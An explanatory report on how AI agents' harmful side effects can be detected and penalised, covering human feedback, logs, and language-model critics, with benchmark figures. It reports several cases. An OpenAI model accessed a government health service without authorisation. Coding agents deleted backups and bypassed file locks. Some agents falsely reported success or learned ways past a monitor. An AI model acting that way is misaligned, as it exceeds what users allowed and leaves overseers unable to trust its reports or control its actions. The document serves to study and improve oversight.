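In June 2026, an AI agent caused a side effect that its developer, OpenAI, didn't discover for nearly two months. OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental internal model, and one task was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions. OpenAI intended the model to use published figures. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), citing the company's statement, reports that the model instead gained non-public access to a statistics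 service run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. The model ran commands, retrieved internal files and credentials, and wrote its own files. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the model accessed anyone's medical records.

This happened early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI had documented it by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament. The company had begun reviewing earlier runs after its agents attacked the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July. It notified the Australian agency on 10 September. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its models were not authorised to use the websites in this way and apologises for its response.

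In this case, a person who judged the model only by its answer would have had nothing to object to, because a correct figure for skin medicines looks the same whether it comes from a published table or from someone else's server. The case is not evidence that approval training causes intrusions.

### Asking the people affected

People who suffer the damage may notice what the trainer misses. Suppose a neighbour downstairs hears half of the scrapes, independently of whether the trainer sees the scratches. Together they notice 60 per cent of the scratches (1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6), and the learned penalty for the boards rises from 2 to 6. That is more than the doormat's 5, so the robot stops scratching the boards. A neighbour who is only home when the trainer is watching would raise the penalty less.

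But those affected may not notice anything. The Australian government's systems failed to detect the intrusion, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation will examine why. At a parliamentary hearing, an OpenAI executive agreed that the breach might not have been discovered without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

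A complaint also has to reach somebody who can change the agent. Even OpenAI's warning went to a public inbox for security tips, where nobody at the agency saw it for almost 36 hours. A neighbour who hears scraping may not know that a robot is causing it, or where to find the button for marking its behaviour as bad.

### Caution where nobody has looked

The robot could also stop treating unseen effects as harmless. If it assigns a provisional penalty of 10 to every push whose results nobody has inspected, it will choose the doormat, with its known penalty of 5, over the unexamined boards. But it will also dirty the doormat to avoid a harmless path behind the sofa, until someone inspects the path and removes the provisional penalty. The method therefore works best when few places need inspecting and they are easy to check.

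Asking before acting is another form of caution. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) considers an agent that faces *T* jobs, a share *γ* of them ambiguous. If the agent never asks beforehand, its errors grow in proportion to *γT*. If it asks *k* questions about each ambiguous job, and each question divides the possibilities evenly among *m* answers, the expected errors on those jobs fall to about *γT · m^(−k)* at most. With 1,000 jobs, a tenth of them ambiguous, asking two questions with four possible answers about each ambiguous job would leave at most about six expected errors.

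The ambiguity in that proof is about what the user wants, which the user can usually explain. But asking about hidden damage helps only if the question prompts somebody to look, because an owner who has never lifted the rug may say that the boards under it are fine.

### Records and spot checks

The trainer can also compare the situation before and after the task. A program can list every file an agent has changed, and the trainer can then disapprove of a deletion they would otherwise have missed. In a living room, the owner would have to photograph the boards under the rug. The comparison misses anything outside the area it covers. For example, a comparison of OpenAI's own files would not have revealed the files the model wrote on the Medicare server.

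Logs can reveal more than the trainer sees, but only if somebody reads them. Information Age reports that OpenAI's review of old runs covers about 50 petabytes of data, uses around 7,000 dedicated processors and costs more than $500,000 a day. Reviewers who find an incident can still misjudge its severity. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI denied that the model had accessed credentials, but its later statement listed them among the things the model retrieved.

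Logs can also have gaps. OpenAI (2026) describes an unrelated fault in its audit logs, which customers use to check activity on their accounts. A missing setting caused the system to drop some events from November 2025, and the company found out only when customers reported the problem in February 2026. A learner that treated an empty log as approval would make the same mistake as one that treated a trainer's silence as approval.

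Full inspections take a lot of effort, but a robot may need only a few. Lang and colleagues mention possibly combining full observations with partial ones that are easier to get. Suppose the owner lifts the rug after a random 5 per cent of crossings, or ten out of 200. If the robot simply adds the results to its other feedback, the share of scratches that the owner notices rises from 20 to 24 per cent and the penalty rises from 2 to 2.4, which doesn't change the robot's behaviour. If it estimates the penalty from the inspected crossings alone, it gets the correct value of 10.

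This works only if the robot can't predict which crossings the owner will inspect. Otherwise, it could learn to avoid the rug only on those crossings. The owner also has to think of looking under the rug.

Continuous monitoring can shorten the delay. OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training, with an alarm for unintended use of the internet. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports that this let the company alert the New South Wales government to a later intrusion within 48 hours. People could not read this many records themselves, and OpenAI already uses AI models to help search the old ones.

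## Language models as substitutes for human approval

A language-model critic is a language model, sometimes one that also reads images, that approves or disapproves of an agent's actions in place of a human trainer. It can judge every step an agent takes without getting tired, read logs that no person has time for, and often recognise a harmful command that its user doesn't understand.

People judge long runs of routine actions badly. Claude Code, a program from the AI company Anthropic that writes software and runs commands on a user's computer, used to ask by default for permission before running commands or changing files. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97 per cent of the requests. The company paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study and replaced the text of one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command.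 The testers refused 13.6 per cent of these commands, while a critic blocked 89 per cent of them. Testers refused about 17 per cent early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests, while the critic's rate didn't change.

The testers were not working on their own projects, and people probably protect their own files more carefully. Fatigue may not be the only cause of the decline, because a tester who has seen 50 harmless requests has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless too. Both fatigue and this expectation would also affect someone who watches a robot all day.

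### From rating answers to judging actions

The idea comes from chatbot training. In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's 2022 method, a language model compares pairs of answers using a list of written principles, and its choices replace human judgements of harmlessness. The developers then train the chatbot on those choices, much as in RLHF. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from AI feedback.

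A language model can read all of an answer it is judging, but an agent's action also changes files, accounts or rooms, and the model can assess only the changes described in its input. ToolEmu, a 2023 test system, avoided real damage by using one language model to imitate the agent's tools and another to look for risks in the resulting record.

### A worked example

In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked four coding agents to tidy a folder containing two junk files, two project files and a backup called .env.old, which held the only copy of a database address and an access key. Three of the agents deleted the backup.

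Suppose a user instead asks for more disk space, and the agent proposes to delete all five files. A critic could receive this:

| Input | Content |
|---|---|
| Task | "The disk is nearly full. Please free up some space." |
| Proposed action | Delete every file in the folder |
| State before | Five files, with no other copy of .env.old |
| Predicted state after | An empty folder and more free space |

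The designer would do better to ask which deletions the request covers and whether the user could undo the others. The critic should then approve deleting the junk files and object to the rest, most strongly to deleting the backup. If the designer asks only whether the action achieves the task, the right answer is yes, even though the action also deletes the backup.

The critic needs to see the state before the action, because without it the old backup looks like junk. Anthropic now shows its critic the current status of a project before any command that could discard unsaved work. The state after the action is harder to supply if the critic has to judge the action before it runs. In TS-Bench, a test set that *StepGuard* (2026) uses, the critic receives the available tools, the history and a proposed action, and has to predict any harm. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) uses a system that rolls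 back a blocked command and tells the agent why. Rollback can restore deleted files, but it can't undo actions such as sending an email.

### Turning the verdict into a penalty

The designer can record each of the model's objections as a fixed penalty *k*, as with a human trainer, or have the model grade the harm. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in past sessions from 0 to 10, with examples as a standard for severity. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and irreversible damage to a whole company scores 10. But these grades, like a person's, only rank the harms. A planner that added them up would treat seven deletions graded 1 as equal to deleting rows from a live database, so someone still has to convert the grades into penalties.

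The designer can then subtract the penalty from the task reward during training, or use the verdict only to block the action.

Either way, the designer should first compare the critic's verdicts with human ones. Let *h* be the share of harmful actions that the critic flags, and *f* the share of harmless actions that it flags by mistake. If a share *π* of some kind of deletion is harmful, the critic flags a share

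*r = πh + (1 − π)f*

which gives

*π = (r − f) / (h − f)*

Suppose people label 50 deletions as harmful and 50 as harmless, and the critic flags 45 of the first group and 10 of the second. Then *h* is 0.9 and *f* is 0.2. If the critic later flags 41 per cent of deletions of old backups (*r* = 0.41), the estimated share of harmful ones is *π* = (0.41 − 0.2)/(0.9 − 0.2) = 0.3. With *k* = 10, the average penalty should be 3 rather than the uncorrected 4.1. The correction fails if the critic is much worse at judging backups than at judging the files in the human sample. It is also unreliable when *h* and *f* are nearly equal, because a small error in *r* then causes a large error in *π*.

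### How often coding agents overstep

Qu and colleagues ran coding agents through 500 scenarios in which an agent could finish a harmless task without exceeding its permission. With the same underlying model, Claude Code overstepped in 27.7 per cent of runs and OpenHands, which asks before continuing, in 1.1 per cent. In a set of 76 scenarios, deleting the paragraph that stated what the user had authorised from the request raised Claude Code's rate from 0 to 17.1 per cent with one model.

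Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) also found, in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, that agents often delete files without being asked. On file-management tasks, agents running GPT-5 did so in 24 per cent of cases with one framework and 16.5 per cent with another.

Do and colleagues detected missing files by comparing the file lists before and after each run, and used a language-model judge only for less clear-cut questions, such as whether a change to the computer's settings was necessary. Qu and colleagues used fixed rules throughout. In a check of 50 runs, the rules caught every case that a person considered overstepping, though about a quarter of their alarms were false. Rules take less computation and are more predictable than a critic, but somebody has to list the forbidden actions beforehand, so a critic could help most with harms that nobody listed.

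Both studies used tasks that the researchers designed, so the rates don't show how often ordinary users lose files. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, started from 100 real coding sessions and had a language model continue each one in the user's place. A critic scored how far the agents exceeded their instructions on a scale from 1 to 10. The three agents averaged between 1.38 and 1.53, and about seven in ten continuations scored 1. But in some situations the agents overstepped their instructions nearly every time. For example, when a file was locked, they bypassed the lock in 87 to 94 per cent of sessions.

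### Missed harms and false alarms

Language models have judged side effects poorly on web tasks. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRewardBench*, collected 1,302 runs by web-browsing agents. Experts marked whether each run succeeded and whether it risked side effects, such as buying products the user hadn't asked for. Language models then answered the same questions. Experts had flagged at most 14.1 per cent of the runs that any one model flagged for side effects.

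The published percentages imply that 72 of the 1,106 test runs had side effects, so if a critic flagged every run, 6.5 per cent of its flags would be correct. GPT-4o did barely better, at 7.7 per cent. It flagged about 860 runs and found 66 of the 72 with side effects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, using the final screenshot, flagged about 230 and found 32.

The question's wording may be part of the problem, since "unnecessary actions that could lead to unintended side effects" could be read literally to include almost any stray click. The models are also from 2024 and early 2025.

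The newer critic in Claude Code did much better, though on a different kind of case. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a fast first check that errs on the side of blocking and a slower second check that reasons about whatever the first flags. The company tested the critic on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted.

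The table also shows how these errors would affect a learned penalty. Suppose an agent can free the same disk space by deleting the backup or by clearing three harmless caches. Suppose also that each flag counts as 10 and the critic's errors are random.

| Critic | Harms missed | False alarms | Penalty for the backup | Penalty for three caches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, web runs | 8% | about 76% | 9.2 | 23 |
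| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, web runs | 56% | about 19% | 4.4 | 5.7 |
| Claude Code, first check | 6.6% | 8.5% | 9.3 | 2.6 |
| Claude Code, both checks | 17% | 0.4% | 8.3 | 0.1 |

With either of the first two critics, the agent would learn to delete the backup, because false alarms on the three harmless actions would outnumber true alarms on the one harmful action. The web figures are for whole runs, so this is only an illustration. But it shows why a low false-alarm rate matters even more than a high detection rate in a penalty function when the safe route takes more steps.

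The 17 per cent miss rate is uncertain because it is based on only 52 cases, about nine of which were missed. If the cases were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. They were not quite random, because they came from sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, and so exclude harms that nobody noticed. When harm is rare, most blocks are false alarms even if the false-alarm rate is very low. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, the full critic correctly blocks an average of 0.83 actions per 1,000 and wrongly blocks about 4, so about five blocks in six are mistakes.

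*AgentAuditor* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports a much better benchmark score, 96.1 per cent accuracy on *R-Judge* (2024), a set of agent records that trained annotators labelled safe or unsafe. The method selects representative records, roughly a tenth of a dataset, and has the critic explain the correct label for each. For each new case, the critic receives the most similar explanations as a guide. This probably works best when somebody has already labelled a similar harm.

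Clear labels also make the test easier. *R-Judge*'s annotators cross-checked their labels to avoid ambiguity, and *StepGuard* drops the controversial cases from part of TS-Bench. Both choices are sensible for measuring accuracy, but many of the cases a side-effect critic has to judge would be ambiguous or controversial.

### Critics that read images

A critic for a household robot would have to judge from pictures. The closest of these tests use computer screens. In Lù and colleagues' study, GPT-4o mini detected 70.8 per cent of the runs with side effects when given only a text description of the final page. When the researchers added a screenshot, it detected 31.9 per cent, and the runs it flagged were no more likely to have side effects.

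Testing such critics takes a lot of human work. Labelling and checking *OSReward* (2026), a set of computer tasks recorded as screenshots, took about 800 hours. The set includes runs by many agents, so that a critic can't do well by learning only one agent's behaviour.

In *CUARewardBench* (2025), annotators consider both whether the agent followed the instruction and whether it caused harmful side effects, then give one verdict on success. A critic trained to predict that verdict would combine task success and side effects in one signal, as a single approval button does. The benchmark also labels individual steps, including bad steps in successful runs, and those labels would be more useful for learning a penalty function.

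This evidence does not show how well a critic would notice a stain on a rug. A model that can predict that wet boxes leave marks could give a disapproval signal before any stain appears, but it may not do so reliably. In *OOD-MMSafe*, image-reading models did worse on harmful consequences than on openly malicious requests.

### Whose tolerance the critic applies

A language model critic trained on text from millions of people may apply general norms where the penalty should reflect one user's tolerance. For example, users differ in how much they mind losing old files.

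In Lim and Neo's study, a person judged 30 of the cases the critic had judged, without seeing its verdicts. The person reached a decision on 28 and agreed with the critic on 25. In the other three, a user had asked a question and the agent had edited comments or documentation while answering. The critic objected because its instructions prohibited any edit, but the person allowed harmless ones. Such cases were common, so Lim and Neo estimate that only 55 per cent of the critic's objections of this kind matched the person's judgement.

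They conclude that the person misread the instructions and keep the strict standard, which is reasonable for comparing agents. But when the goal is to learn one user's penalties, the person's leniency is what the agent should learn. Luo and colleagues allow for both views by labelling the same 1,476 records twice, once by a strict standard and once by a lenient one. These labels show whether a critic can follow a given standard, but not which standard a particular user holds.

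Whether a user would approve of an action depends on what they have authorised as well as on their tastes. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tests critics on the same operation in four contexts that differ in what the user has authorised. Claude Code's critic seems to be weakest at judging authorisation. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the critic identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as authorised. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes) hasn't authorised it to overwrite the project's history.

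Users can tell a critic more about themselves. Claude Code lets them list trusted services, forbidden actions and exceptions, though they have to think of these in advance. A critic could also look up the user's past verdicts, using the method that Luo and colleagues apply to general safety labels. If the user had once objected to losing an old backup, the critic would receive that case the next time a similar action came up. Luo and colleagues didn't test this, and it would still require the user to give feedback.

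### Persuasive explanations

An agent's account of its own work can mislead a critic. In one of Lù and colleagues' examples, an agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then reported success. The critic repeated the claim and marked the run successful. Lim and Neo describe an agent that removed a deliberate lock from a file and presented each step as a routine repair.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied 20,574 real coding sessions and used developers' complaints to identify failures. Failures became less common over time, but agents' inaccurate reports about their own work made up a growing share of them.

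Anthropic's solution is to give its critic the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's comments or the output of its tools. Including them made the critic worse at catching actions that went too far. When the company also removed the user's messages, the critic missed even fewer harms, but it blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

The drawback of this rule is that it also hides explanations that are true and relevant. If an agent deletes a job that the user never named, the critic can't distinguish whether the agent looked up the right job or made up the name. In the disk-space example, the rule could hide a search showing that no other copy of the backup exists. A designer can avoid this by having a separate program check for copies and send the result directly to the critic.

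### Blind spots in common

If the agent and the critic are similar models, they may overlook the same harms. Suppose each fails to recognise a valuable backup 10 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both fail in 1 per cent of cases. If they fail on the same files, both fail in 10 per cent of cases, and the critic catches none of the agent's mistakes.

Models from the same family often judge each other. Claude Code's critic runs on a Claude model, and Lim and Neo used one DeepSeek model to judge another. Lim and Neo acknowledge that this could have affected their results, but they did not measure how much the two models' mistakes overlapped.

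A critic similar to the agent may still catch what the agent ignored, because the agent's instructions are about finishing the task while the critic's are about harm and permission. Anthropic found that its critic usually recognised the danger even in cases it got wrong, which supports this, although the company could only examine misses that somebody had found. A critic from another developer might help, but both models could still lack the same facts about the user's files.

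### From detecting harm to reducing it

The most direct response to detecting a harmful action is to block it, and Anthropic has some evidence that this works outside the laboratory. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3 per cent of those with human approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the critic. However, users weren't randomly assigned to the two groups, and those who choose manual approval may do riskier work. Anthropic's own model also graded the harm.

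An agent trained on a critic's verdicts may learn to satisfy the critic instead of avoiding harm. Constitutional AI is evidence that AI feedback can make a chatbot's answers less harmful, but it doesn't cover the side effects of an agent's actions, such as deleted files. Lù and colleagues suggest using verdicts on side effects to penalise an agent during training. They don't test this, and the false alarms in their results would make it risky. The other benchmarks also measure only what critics detect, so they don't show what an agent would learn from the verdicts.

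A critic that misses 17 per cent of harmful actions would not necessarily leave 17 per cent of the harm after training. Suppose there are ten harmful shortcuts to a task, and the critic misses each one with probability 0.17, independently of the others. The chance that it misses at least one is

*1 − 0.83¹⁰ ≈ 0.84*

An agent that tries all ten and keeps whichever earns the most reward will usually find a shortcut that the critic doesn't penalise, much as the Road Runner agent found a way past the Blocker.

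Current agents already try alternatives when something stops them. One of Lim and Neo's agents tried six ways around a locked file. A written rule against changing such files kept two of the three agents from ever doing so, but the third, Kimi K3, still broke the rule in 13 of 100 sessions. Telling an agent why it was blocked can help it find a safer method, but in training it could also show the agent which wording or command to avoid so that it isn't blocked again.

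Retraining the critic on newly found mistakes helps, as it did in Road Runner. Researchers should also measure the damage without relying on the critic, to find out whether training reduced harm. They could train one agent with the critic's penalty and another without it, then compare the files before and after each task and have people inspect the differences. If the agent trained with the penalty received fewer objections but deleted as many valuable files as the other agent, it would have learned only to avoid the critic's objections.

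### Leaving some cases to people

Mixed systems let the critic judge routine actions and refer uncertain or severe ones to people. Claude Code hands control back to the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4 per cent, three false alarms in a row would be very unlikely if they were independent. Three blocks in a row therefore suggest that the agent is persisting with something harmful or that the critic has misunderstood the task, and a person can resolve either problem.

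This doesn't help with harms that the critic misses, since the user never hears about them. Disagreements between the two checks in Claude Code could reveal some of these harms. For every 10,000 harmless actions, the first check flags about 850 and the second releases about 810 of those. The second check also releases roughly a tenth of the harmful actions. A person who reviewed every disagreement could catch those, but reviewing the 810 harmless actions as well would bring back the original problem of inattention. Reviewing only the irreversible actions, such as deleting a file with no copy, would be more manageable.

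Adding a person to every decision isn't enough. In the study with 1,053 testers, people caught only six dangerous commands that the critic had allowed. If either could block a command, the two together would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, or 89.6 per cent, compared with 89.0 per cent for the critic alone. People might do better if they reviewed only a few requests, each with a specific warning, but the study didn't test this.

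People may judge larger decisions better than smaller ones. Claude Code users rejected 39 per cent of the plans they saw but only 3 per cent of requests for single actions. A rejected plan isn't necessarily harmful, but the difference suggests that people read plans more carefully. The user could approve a plan such as "clear the caches and keep all backups" once, and a language model acting as critic could then check each deletion against that plan.

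People also have to check some of the actions that the critic approves, or nobody will know how many harmful actions it misses. If one action in 1,000 is harmful and the critic misses 17 per cent of those, a person checking a random sample would have to review about 5,900 actions to find one miss. People would find misses faster by sampling mostly deletions and changes to shared systems, but only for the kinds of damage they thought to look for.
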